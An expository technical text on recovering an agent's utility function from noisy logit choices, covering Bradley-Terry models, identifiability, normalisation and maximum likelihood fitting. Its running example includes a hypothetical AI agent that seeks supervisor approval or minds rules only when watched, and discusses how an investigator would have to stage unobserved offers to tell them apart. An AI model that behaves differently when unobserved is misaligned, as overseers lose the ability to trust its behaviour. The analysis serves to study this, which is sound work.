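# Choosing Queries to Infer an Agent's Objective from Noisy Choices: Fisher Information and the Limits of Identifiability

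## The agent, the queries and the logit choice model

Economists, psychologists, statisticians and machine learning researchers all study how to infer an agent's objective from its choices. An investigator observes which options an agent picks, assumes that the picks reflect a utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, higher for the options the agent favours), and infers the function from the picks. Economists have done this with commuters and shoppers, and psychologists with people judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In machine learning the task is part of inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to pursue a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward from the agent's behaviour.

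Suppose developers have trained an AI agent whose objective is not written down anywhere. An investigator can only offer the agent options and record its choices. The agent is somewhat erratic, so it may respond to the same offer differently on different days. Some answers narrow down its utility function far more than others, and Fisher information measures how much. The problem of identifiability is that some utility functions lead to exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

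Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, poses the task in a military setting. A drone manoeuvres in front of an adversary's radar, and the drone's operators record how the radar adapts. They want to know whether the radar maximises a utility function and, if so, which one, so that they can predict its next response. In classical inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst passively observes whatever behaviour occurs, but Krishnamurthy's observer probes the system, as an investigator with a list of offers does.

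In the training of language models the roles are reversed, with people making the choices and the machine inferring what they want. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces the methods of this training back to economists' models of discrete choice. Other researchers have since applied the same tools to the language models themselves. For instance, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates a model's loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed) from its actions and compares the estimate with the model's own account.

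### Queries, features and utility weights

A *query* is a set of two or more options from which the agent picks one. The investigator describes each option by its features, a list of numbers x, and assumes that the option's utility is the weighted sum θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … The *utility weights* θ (theta) are how much the agent values one unit of each feature. When a query has two options, with features x and x′, only the *feature difference* d = x − x′ matters, because the utilities differ by θ·d.

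A weighted sum of features can represent many utility functions. As McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the features can be any numerical functions of the raw data. They can include a squared count or a product of two counts, and with enough such terms the sum can approximate any smooth utility function, though each added term is another weight to estimate.

An example agent compares work plans by two features, the number of tasks finished and the number of rules broken. Its weights, which the investigator does not know, are θ = (1, −2). A finished task adds one unit of utility and a broken rule removes two, so two extra tasks exactly offset one extra broken rule. The investigator has three queries, and in each the agent can accept a new plan or keep its current one. In query A, the new plan has one more finished task, d = (1, 0). In query B, it has one more broken rule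 and the same number of finished tasks, d = (0, 1). In query C, it has two more finished tasks and one more broken rule, d = (2, 1). A perfectly consistent agent would always accept the new plan in A, always refuse it in B and have no preference in C.

### From noisy utility to the logit rule

To get probabilities out of utilities, the random utility model adds noise. Train (2003), in *Logit*, splits the utility of each option into a part that the researcher knows up to some parameters and an unknown part that the researcher treats as random. With the weighted sum as the known part, the utility of option i is

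Uᵢ = θ·xᵢ + εᵢ/β

and the agent picks the option with the largest Uᵢ. The terms εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). The *inverse temperature* β (beta) sets how much the noise matters, and a higher β means less random choices. At β = 1 the noise on each option has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is more than one finished task is worth to the example agent.

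The two-option rule follows from a short integral. Let option 1 be the new plan and write a = βθ·d. The agent accepts when ε₂ is smaller than ε₁ + a. Hold ε₁ fixed at some value t. The probability that ε₂ falls below t + a is exp(−exp(−(t + a))), and the density of ε₁ at t is exp(−t) exp(−exp(−t)). Their product is exp(−t) exp(−(1 + exp(−a)) exp(−t)), which has to be integrated over all t. Substituting u = exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−(1 + exp(−a))u) from zero to infinity, and that equals 1/(1 + exp(−a)). So

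P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ·d)).

This is the *logit choice model*, which machine-learning researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. The model is the same as the Bradley-Terry model when the agent chooses between two options.

With k options the trick is to get back to two. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, singles out one option, i, and replaces all its rivals by the best of them. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is again a Gumbel variable, here centred on (1/β) log Σ exp(βθ·xⱼ), with the sum running over the rivals. Option i therefore faces a single opponent with that utility. Putting it into the two-option formula makes the exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves

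P(i) = exp(βθ·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βθ·xⱼ),

where the sum now runs over every option in the query.

For the example agent at β = 1 the rule gives these probabilities:

| Query | New plan against the current one | d | θ·d | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one more task | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | one more broken rule | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.119 |
| C | two more tasks, one more broken rule | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

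Doubling β to 2 would raise the probability of accepting A to 0.881, cut B's to 0.018 and leave C's at 0.5. Doubling the weights would have the same effect, because only the product βθ enters the formula. Analysts therefore commonly fix the scale at 1, as Bierlaire notes.

Although a nuisance, the noise also carries information about the agent's objective. An agent that never erred would refuse query B every time, whether it weighed a broken rule as heavily as two tasks or three, so the investigator could not tell from that query which weight it used. The logit agent accepts B with probability 0.119 at the lower weight and 0.047 at the higher. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the errorless limit, in which β grows without bound and the observer learns from each choice only that the chosen option was at least as good as the others. Krishnamurthy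 works with errorless choices, where any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the data equally well, and therefore reports a set of utility functions rather than a single best estimate.

The noise represents different things for different agents. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a numerical score, then draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where temperature is an adjustable setting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this procedure is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise, in which the scores are the utilities and the temperature is the size of the noise. At temperature zero the draw is no longer random, but *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) still fits a logit model to answers produced this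 way. In that case, the noise represents whatever varies between dilemmas and is missing from the features.

Both readings have a long history. McFadden observed that a single subject who draws a fresh utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different ones. The two readings still give a fitted β different meanings. If the agent samples, β describes how erratic it is when it meets the same query again, whereas if it always repeats itself, a low β is a sign that the investigator's features describe the options badly.

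### Other routes to the same formula, and the Gaussian alternative

The logit choice model can be derived from many starting points besides Gumbel noise, so the case for it doesn't rest only on the neat integral that Gumbel noise gives. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen of these derivations for the two-option case.

The best known is the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It requires that the odds between any two options do not depend on which other options are in the query. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the example agent chooses among its current plan, the new plan from A and the new plan from B, the logit rule gives them probabilities of 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035. The odds of A's plan against the current one are 2.72 to 1, the same as when those two were the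 only options.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential from this axiom and the assumption that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities, through some increasing function ψ. For three options, the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third must equal the odds of the first against the third, so ψ(s)ψ(t) = ψ(s + t) for all differences s and t. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. With only two options, any increasing function of the utility difference that keeps the probabilities summing to one satisfies the axiom, so an investigator who uses only pairs has to justify the logit curve in some other way.

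Another derivation of the logit rule assumes that the agent chooses its probabilities p to maximise expected utility plus (1/β)H(p), where the entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is largest when the agent spreads its picks evenly. This is relevant to trained agents because several reinforcement-learning algorithms include such an entropy bonus in the training objective. Language-model training usually uses a penalty for moving away from a reference model instead. Zeng and colleagues give the solution for that case, in which each exponential is multiplied by the probability π₀(i) that the reference model gives to option i. For a pair, the log odds become βθ·d + log(π₀(1)/π₀(2)). An investigator who leaves out the second term will mistake some of the reference model's tendency to favour one option for a difference in utility.

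If the noise is Gaussian instead, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, the probability of acceptance is Φ(θ·d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. If σ matches the spread of the Gumbel model at β = 1, the example agent accepts A with probability 0.709 and B with probability 0.135, against 0.731 and 0.119 under the logit rule. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit real comparisons about equally well. They also repeat an argument that the noise tends to a normal distribution if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and typically to a Gumbel distribution if it is the largest of them. Few investigators could say which case describes their agent better. For pairs, logit is preferred mostly for convenience. For larger queries there was once also a practical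 reason to prefer it, since Thurstone's model has no closed formula there, and in 1976 McFadden judged it impractical beyond four options.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the two-option version of the logit model in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. Luce derived the general rule from his axiom in 1959, and Jacob Marschak showed a year later that it was consistent with utility maximisation. According to Train, A. A. J. Marley showed that Gumbel noise leads to the logit formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that the formula requires Gumbel noise. (McFadden's early papers call this distribution Weibull, a name now usually used for a different one.) In Access Magazine, McFadden recalled drawing on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to turn the model into a practical method.

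### Likelihood

The logit rule turns weights into probabilities, and estimation has to go the other way. The *likelihood* of a set of weights is the probability that the model, with those weights, gives to the answers the agent actually gave. If the noise is independent from one query to the next, this is a product with one factor per answer. Analysts usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

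ℓ(θ) = Σₙ log P(iₙ | query n, θ),

where iₙ is the option the agent picked in query n. The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the θ that makes ℓ(θ) as large as possible. For pairs this is ordinary logistic regression, with the feature differences as the explanatory variables, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* points out.

Suppose the investigator wants to compare the true weights (1, −2) with a more worrying possibility, (1, 0), under which the agent does not care about rules at all. The agent accepts A, refuses B and refuses C. The likelihood of these answers is 0.731 × 0.881 × 0.5 = 0.322 under (1, −2) and 0.731 × 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.044 under (1, 0), so they are about 7.4 times as likely under the true weights. If the agent had accepted C, both likelihoods would have been 0.322, because that answer would have cancelled the evidence from B. Query A does not affect the comparison,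 because both agents accept it with probability 0.731.

### Predicting choices and knowing the objective

Once the investigator has learned from A and B that the weights are close to (1, −2), the model predicts that the agent will accept C half the time, before the agent has seen C. Such predictions are the main practical reason for attributing a utility function to a machine, but they can succeed even if the investigator has the wrong objective. Suppose that every broken rule in the three queries also leaves an entry in a log that supervisors read. An agent that dislikes breaking rules would then accept each query with the same probability as an agent that dislikes log entries, and one fitted model would predict both equally well. Their choices would differ once a query involved breaking a rule without leaving a log entry.

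In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far predictions about an agent extend to new situations. They assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on what the agent may do in an environment where no one has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that ascribing a goal to a system indicates only how well a formal model fits it, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This is not a problem for an investigator who only wants to predict the agent's next choice, but it is for one who wants to know whether the agent minds breaking rules. If this is right, θ is a parameter of the investigator's model and may not correspond to anything in the agent.

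Even when a language model's internals are open and Buchanan and Foster can read the scores behind a choice directly, those scores belong to the answer tokens, "A" or "B", in one particular prompt. The mathematics does not guarantee that a plan keeps its score when it moves from position A to position B, and Buchanan and Foster treat this as something to test.

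## Which objectives the choices can tell apart

Anything about the agent's utility function is unidentifiable if it would remain unknown even after the investigator had repeated every permitted query enough times to learn exactly how often the agent gives each answer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines a model as identifiable if no two different sets of utilities give the same probabilities for all the comparisons on offer. Identifiability therefore depends on which queries are permitted, and adding queries may make more of the utility function identifiable.

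Having too few answers can look like non-identifiability in practice, but more data can fix it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that choose among options with uncertain outcomes, and estimated both their beliefs and their utilities. Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities make the utilities identifiable if the lotteries are varied enough. But when data sets were the same size, including such lotteries narrowed the intervals around the utility estimates by less than 1%.

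The simplest case is an agent that follows the logit choice model exactly and whose choices do not affect what happens later.

### What cancels out of every answer

Adding the same constant c to the utility of every option in a query does not change the choice probabilities. Each exponential in the logit formula becomes exp(β(u + c)) = exp(βc) exp(βu), and the factor exp(βc) cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. This holds even if the constant differs from one query to the next.

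The answers therefore reveal how much the agent prefers one option to another, but not whether it likes either of them. An agent that loves both its current plan and the new one can behave exactly like an agent that hates both. To find out whether it would rather have neither, the investigator must offer "neither" as an option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the same result for the reward models used to train language models. These reward models learn from people's comparisons of two responses to a prompt. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward for each response leaves every comparison probability unchanged, so Zhao warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality.

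An observer also cannot infer the scale of the weights, because only the product βθ affects the choices. An agent with weights (2, −4) and β = 0.5 has the same choice probabilities as the example agent, with weights (1, −2) and β = 1, on every query, including those with more than two options. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in two-player games, where an observer cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from an erratic one with a lot at stake.

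The ratios between weights do not depend on the scale. For both agents, two finished tasks make up for one broken rule. The signs of the weights are identifiable too, but only if the investigator assumes that β is positive, meaning that the agent tends to pick the option it values more. An agent with weights (−1, 2) and β = −1, which tends to pick the option it values less, would give the same answers as the example agent. If the agent accepts every offer exactly half the time, the investigator cannot tell whether it is indifferent to all the features or choosing at random.

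### When the queries determine the weights

Fix β at 1. Solving the two-option formula for the utility difference gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ·d,

where P is the probability of acceptance. The left-hand side is the log odds, so every query with a known probability supplies one linear equation for the weights. Query A gives θ₁ = 1 and query B gives θ₂ = −2, which settles the matter. Query C gives 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, which already follows from A and B. It is still useful as a check on the model: if the agent did not accept C half the time, either the logit curve or the weighted sum of features would be wrong.

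In general, if the weights θ and θ′ give the same probabilities on all permitted queries, then θ·d = θ′·d for every feature difference d, because the logit curve is strictly increasing. The vector v = θ′ − θ is then perpendicular to every d. Conversely, adding any such v to the weights changes no choice probability. The weights are therefore unique exactly when only the zero vector is perpendicular to every d, which means that the feature differences span the feature space. Any non-zero vector perpendicular to every d is an *unidentified direction*.

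With p features, the investigator needs at least p different two-option queries. A query with k options supplies up to k − 1 independent differences, so a single query with four well-chosen options can be enough for three features.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, prove a version of this condition that also allows for known constraints on the weights. One of their examples, with its two features read as tasks and broken rules, has two queries with no option in common:

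- a plan with one task and one broken rule, against a plan with neither, so d = (1, 1)
- a plan with one task, against a plan with one broken rule, so d = (1, −1)

For the example agent, the log odds are −1 and 3. Adding the two equations gives 2θ₁ = 2, so θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −2. The investigator can link the two queries because the model assigns a task the same value in both.

Without features there is no such link. The options might be poems or charities, each with its own utility. Adding a constant to all the utilities never changes an answer, so the investigator sets one of them to zero. The queries form a graph in which each option is a point, and two points are joined if their options appear together in a query. If a path runs from one option to another, the utility differences along it add up to the difference between its ends, so a connected graph determines every utility. If the graph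 is in separate pieces, adding a constant to all the utilities in one piece changes no answer, so utilities in different pieces can't be compared.

Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, reach the same condition through the Fisher information matrix. Once one utility is fixed, the determinant of this matrix is a sum with one positive term for every spanning tree, meaning a set of links that joins all the options without forming a loop. A disconnected graph has no spanning tree, so the determinant is zero. (Even on a connected graph a finite estimate may not exist, since, as *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) recalls, that also depends on which options won.)

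*ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people compare pieces of code only with each other, and never with responses from another domain, the data provide no basis for comparing utilities across the two domains. A reward model with shared features will still produce such a comparison, but the result depends on the assumption that a feature is worth the same in both.

### An agent that values tasks and an agent that values approval

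The work plans could have a third feature, a supervisor's approval score. In every permitted query, approval changes by the number of extra tasks minus the number of extra broken rules, so the feature differences become (1, 0, 1) for A, (0, 1, −1) for B and (2, 1, 1) for C.

An agent with weights (1, −2, 0) values tasks, dislikes breaking rules and doesn't care about approval. An agent with weights (0, −1, 1) doesn't value finishing tasks for its own sake and wants approval. Both have log odds of 1, −2 and 0 on the three queries, so they choose each answer with the same probability, and the investigator can't tell them apart by repeating the queries.

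The investigator could have found this out before asking anything. The *design matrix* has one row for each feature difference, and an unidentified direction is a vector v that gives zero when multiplied by every row:

- A: v₁ + v₃ = 0
- B: v₂ − v₃ = 0
- C: 2v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

A and B require v to be a multiple of (−1, 1, 1), and every such multiple also satisfies C, so there is one unidentified direction. Adding (−1, 1, 1) to (1, −2, 0) once gives (0, −1, 1), and adding it again gives (−1, 0, 2). The three queries also cannot rule out (−1, 0, 2), which describes an agent that dislikes finishing tasks, wants approval and has no objection to breaking rules.

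The calculation uses only the descriptions of the options, and any linear algebra program can do it for a large design. Li and Xu show that the weights are identifiable exactly when a matrix built from the feature differences and the number of times each query appears is positive definite. Repeating a query changes this matrix's entries but not its unidentified directions, so asking query A a million times would not make the weights identifiable.

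Some combinations of weights are identifiable even when the separate weights are not. A combination c·θ is identifiable if c is perpendicular to every unidentified direction. Here θ₁ + θ₃, the combined value of a task and the approval that comes with it, equals 1 for all three agents. But θ₂, how much the agent minds breaking a rule, could be any number.

A new query separates the agents if its feature difference is not perpendicular to v. The most direct such query changes only approval. Two other queries in the table also work.

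| Query | d | Weights (1, −2, 0) | Weights (0, −1, 1) | Weights (−1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| B | (0, 1, −1) | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| C | (2, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More approval, nothing else | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| One more task, same approval | (1, 0, 0) | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| One more broken rule, same approval | (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.5 |

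The log odds on the approval query equal θ₃, and once θ₃ is known, A and B give the other two weights. Any one of the last three queries is enough.

Such a query may be hard to arrange. If supervisors see everything and always score it the same way, the investigator has to create an exception, such as a finished task that the supervisor will never hear about, and the agent has to believe the offer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) contrasts active queries with recorded demonstrations, from which it is generally impossible to identify a reward robustly. Active queries have this advantage only if the investigator uses them to vary features separately that normally change together. If approval still equals tasks minus broken rules in every new offer, even a thousand offers would leave the same direction unidentified.

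### Normalisation and calibration

Analysts set the missing scale and zero point by *normalisation*, a rule that selects one of the models that fit equally well. They may set β to 1, give the weight vector a length of 1, or make the utilities sum to zero. Helzner assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. These conventions add no information about the agent.

Failing to identify the shift and scale of the utility function matters little because, as Pitis notes, the utility function of an agent that maximises expected utility is unique only up to its zero point and unit. A wrong guess about the scale also does limited damage. When Virk and colleagues ran simulations with the assumed length of the weight vector wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the estimated temperature (1/β) was wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights remained accurate.

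Normalising along an unidentified direction such as (−1, 1, 1) is riskier, because models that differ along it predict different answers to new queries. Li and Xu show that an analyst can always get a unique answer by requiring the weights to have no component along the unidentified directions, and that this answer fits all the permitted queries perfectly. In the approval example, this rule gives (0, −1, 1) whichever of the three agents produced the data, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that an agent that cares only about tasks and rules seeks approval. Analysts often add a small penalty on large weights when fitting, which leads to the same answer if the data are plentiful.

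The weights the rule selects also depend on the units. If the analyst counted approval in tenths of a point, the same rule applied to the same data would select weights of about (−0.49, −0.51, 1.49) per original unit, which describe an agent that dislikes finishing tasks.

A *calibration task* adds information about the scale. Suppose developers have trained the agent to collect points in a game, and the investigator is confident that one point is worth one unit of utility to it. The investigator offers two options that differ by one point, and the agent takes the better one 62.2% of the time. The log odds of that choice are 0.5, so β = 0.5. If the log odds for A and B are still 1 and −2, the weights are (2, −4), and a finished task is worth two points. Helzner proves that, in general, if the utilities are known and differ within at least one query, the choice probabilities determine β.

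To use this β for the work plans, the investigator must assume that the agent is equally erratic in both kinds of choice. Helzner makes a similar assumption about choices with stated and unstated probabilities, and calls it substantive and testable. If the agent's β were 1 when it compares work plans, the correct weights would be (1, −2), and the calibration would have doubled them. It is safer to include points in the work-plan queries, because the investigator can then identify the ratio between the weight of a task and the weight of a point without knowing β.

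Without the scale, the investigator also can't compare how strongly different agents care about something. Suppose one agent's fitted weights are (1, −2) and another's are (2, −4), both with β set to 1. The second agent may care twice as much about everything, or it may be half as noisy, so the investigator can't conclude that it is more averse to breaking rules. If its weights were (2, −3), the investigator could say that it would accept a broken rule in exchange for fewer tasks than the first agent would (1.5 instead of 2). Expressing both agents' weights in points removes β from the comparison, but requires assuming that a point matters equally to both.

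The same problem affects attempts to compare how consistently agents pursue their goals. Helzner cites the economist Nathaniel Wilcox, who argues that a logit model's β can be compared between contexts only if the utility scale is normalised in each. Helzner estimated β for two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on gambles with urns. Because of this problem, the results supported comparisons within one experimental design but no overall ranking of the models.

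### Features that never vary, and features that nobody listed

If a feature has the same value for every option in a query, it drops out of that query. If this happens in every query, its column in the design matrix contains only zeros and its weight could be anything. Suppose a supervisor watches the agent during half of the queries. Within each query, the supervisor is either present for both options or absent for both, so the investigator cannot learn from the choices whether the agent likes being watched. The investigator can still learn whether the agent minds broken rules more when watched, by adding a feature equal to the number of broken rules when the supervisor is present and zero otherwise, because this feature can differ between the options.

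The choice of pairs has the same effect in the training of language models. Zhao notes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format and when to refuse, but not about subtle aspects of truthfulness. In another of Zhao's examples, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. That comparison does not determine how much the rater values caution and brevity individually. More comparisons would help only if they included pairs in which the two trade off differently.

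Features the investigator has not thought of are a worse problem, because checking the design matrix does not reveal them. If the investigator had listed only tasks and broken rules, the feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) would span the feature space. The fit would be perfect, with estimated weights (1, −2), even if the agent's true weights were (0, −1, 1) or (−1, 0, 2). The spanning condition guarantees unique weights only if the agent cares only about the listed features.

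An investigator who suspects that the features leave something out could give each option its own extra utility to absorb it. But the extra utilities can also absorb the value of the listed features, so the weights are no longer identifiable. Li and Xu describe a standard remedy, which requires the extra utilities to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with the listed features. This makes the weights unique again, but only by attributing to the listed features any value that an unlisted one shares with them. If approval follows tasks, for example, its value counts as the value of tasks. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* recommends features that change between comparisons while the option stays the same, such as home advantage in sport or an item's position in a list. An option's extra utility is the same in every comparison, so it cannot account for the effect of those changes.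 For a work plan, the investigator could offer the same plan several times with a different approval score each time.

The agent's beliefs can affect its choices in the same way as an unlisted feature. If an agent accepts a plan that may break a rule, it may not mind breaking rules, or it may think that the plan is unlikely to break one. In Helzner's model, beliefs and utilities affect choices only through expected utility, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. When the investigator states the probabilities and the agent accepts them, the agent's own beliefs no longer affect its choices. Helzner shows that the utilities of K outcomes are then identifiable if the lotteries differ in K − 1 independent directions and the queries link them. This is the spanning condition again, with probabilities as the features. Helzner checked it for a design with three outcomes and 15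 lotteries, and found the required two independent directions.

### Experiments designed to identify a utility function

An investigator who can ask only a few queries needs a way to rank them. Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, give a theory of how a rational analyst should rank experiments meant to identify a subject's utility function. The analyst starts with a set of possible utility functions and assigns a probability to each part of the set. The subject always picks the best option, without noise, so each answer rules out some utility functions.

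They argue for three principles:

- *Information Monotonicity*: the analyst prefers an experiment that always narrows the possibilities at least as much as another.
- *Structural Invariance*: if two experiments can lead to the same set of conclusions, they have the same value, however different they look.
- *Identification Separability*: the value of a conclusion does not depend on what the analyst would have learned had the subject chosen differently.

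Payró and Piermont prove that an analyst who ranks randomised experiments by expected utility follows these principles exactly when the value of an experiment is

Σ μ(W) τ(W),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Here W is the set of utility functions consistent with an answer, μ(W) is its prior probability, and τ(W) is how much the analyst values knowing that the true function lies in W.

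The function τ can represent different aims. Setting τ(W) = −log μ(W) makes the value of an experiment equal to the expected reduction in the entropy of the analyst's beliefs. Suppose the analyst thinks (1, −2, 0) and (0, −1, 1) equally likely. Query A has no value, because both agents would accept. An offer of one more task and one point less approval has a utility of 1 for the agent that values tasks and −1 for the agent that values approval. Only the agent that values tasks would accept, so the query has a value of one bit. If the prior probabilities were 3/4 and 1/4, the value would be 0.81 bits. If the analyst only wants to test a hypothesis, such as whether the agent minds breaking rules, τ can instead be 1 for answers that settle it and 0 for all others. The value of a query is then the probability that it will settle the question.

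When utility is linear, experiments with quite different menus can be equivalent under Structural Invariance. Payró and Piermont construct two such experiments, each with two menus of lotteries over the same three prizes. Both sort the possible utility functions into the same six groups, so the analyst should be indifferent between them. Averaging every option in a menu with a common lottery also leaves the possible conclusions unchanged, because only differences between options matter.

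The theorem also assumes that, for any division of the possible utility functions into finitely many groups, the analyst can run an experiment that reveals which group contains the true one. Payró and Piermont show that this assumption holds for expected-utility maximisers if the analyst can offer any finite menu of lotteries, under a standard condition that rules out ties. It fails for an investigator restricted to queries A, B and C, because no available experiment distinguishes the agent that values tasks from the agent that values approval.

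A logit agent's choices are noisy, and it gives every answer with positive probability, so no single answer rules out any weights. The analyst has to measure how far an answer shifts the odds between them. The theory also takes the set of possible utility functions as given. If the analyst did not consider approval as a feature, the set leaves out every function that involves it, and no value of τ will lead the analyst to test for those functions.

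## Fitting the utilities by maximum likelihood

In practice, the investigator must estimate the weights from a limited number of answers. With the logit choice model and a utility that is a weighted sum of features, a computer can find the maximum likelihood estimate in a few steps if it exists, but with few answers, often no such estimate exists. β is 1 in this section unless stated otherwise.

### The gradient and the Hessian

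For a query with two options, let y be 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses, and let p be the probability of acceptance under the weights θ. The answer adds yθ·d − log(1 + exp(θ·d)) to the log-likelihood. The derivative of this term with respect to θ is (y − p)d, so the gradient over all the answers is

∇ℓ = Σₙ (yₙ − pₙ) dₙ.

The derivative of p is p(1 − p)d. The matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, is therefore

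H = −Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) dₙdₙᵀ,

where ddᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two entries of d.

With k options, the log-probability of picking option i is θ·xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ). Its derivative is xᵢ − x̄, where x̄ = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ is the average of the options' features, weighted by their choice probabilities. The derivative of pⱼ is pⱼ(xⱼ − x̄), so differentiating again gives

H = −Σₙ Σⱼ pⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ₙ)(xⱼ − x̄ₙ)ᵀ.

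The inner sum is the covariance matrix of the features when an option is drawn with the model's probabilities, so the Hessian is minus a sum of covariance matrices. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) gives the special case for pairs of options without features, where d has a 1 for one option, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere.

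For any direction v, the curvature vᵀHv is minus the sum, over the queries, of the variance of v·x. A variance is never negative, so the log-likelihood is concave. Its curvature along v is zero only if v·x is the same for all the options in every query, which makes v an unidentified direction. The log-likelihood is therefore strictly concave exactly when the feature differences span the feature space. H depends on the queries and the weights but not on the answers, so an investigator can use it to rank queries before asking them.

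### Finding the maximum

Because the log-likelihood is concave, any weights at which its gradient is zero are a maximum likelihood estimate. At these weights, the total of each feature over the chosen options equals the total the model predicts.

Suppose the example agent answers queries A, B and C ten times each and accepts 7, 1 and 5 times. At θ = (0, 0), every acceptance probability is one half and the gradient of the log-likelihood is (2, −4). Each step of Newton's method approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic with the same gradient and Hessian at the current point, then moves to the quadratic's peak. Starting from (0, 0), the first step reaches (0.8, −1.6), the second (0.97, −1.99) and the third (0.99, −2.04), which is the maximum to two decimals. At the maximum, the expected totals across the accepted plans equal the observed totals of 17 extra tasks and 6 extra broken rules.

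For options without features there is an older method, due to Zermelo. Give each option a strength π, the exponential of its utility, and repeatedly replace it by

πᵢ ← Wᵢ / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ),

where Wᵢ is the number of times the agent picked option i and nᵢⱼ is the number of queries that set i against j. If a finite estimate exists, this iteration reaches it from any starting point, though often slowly. Newman proposed a family of variants, the fastest of which in experiments is usually

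πᵢ ← [Σⱼ wᵢⱼπⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)] / [Σⱼ wⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)],

where wᵢⱼ counts the times the agent picked i over j. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that its success depends on updating the strengths one at a time.

An example with two options shows why. If the agent picks the first over the second eight times out of ten, the correct ratio of their strengths is 4. The update rule sets the first strength to 4 times the second, and the second to a quarter of the first. When both updates use the old values and the strengths start equal, the ratio alternates between 16 and 1 forever. Updating the first strength and then using its new value to update the second gives the correct ratio after one pass. Han and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time updates always converge from a starting point near the solution.

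Similar iterations work for larger queries. In *ChoiceRank*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) treat each click on a web page as a choice among the page's links. Their algorithm handles a network with over a hundred billion links on a single machine. They note that the log-likelihood is concave in the utilities, which are the logarithms of the strengths, but not in the strengths themselves.

The log-likelihood is concave even if the agent does not follow the logit model, because concavity depends only on the formula. Suppose the investigator asks A, B and C a hundred times each and the agent accepts 70, 10 and 90 times. The log-likelihood again has a single peak, at (1.61, −1.61), and Newton's method finds it just as easily. But those weights predict 83, 17 and 83 acceptances, and no other weights fit better.

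### Answers with no finite estimate

A concave function can also keep increasing without reaching a maximum. Suppose the investigator asks only A and B, ten times each, and the agent accepts A seven times and refuses B every time. The true weight on broken rules is −2, so ten refusals of B are not unusual, with probability 0.881¹⁰ = 0.28. They add −10 log(1 + exp(θ₂)) to the log-likelihood, which is −1.27 at θ₂ = −2, −0.067 at −5 and −0.0005 at −10. Every decrease in θ₂ improves the fit, so θ₂ has no finite estimate. The estimate of θ₁ is unaffected, at log(7/3) = 0.85.

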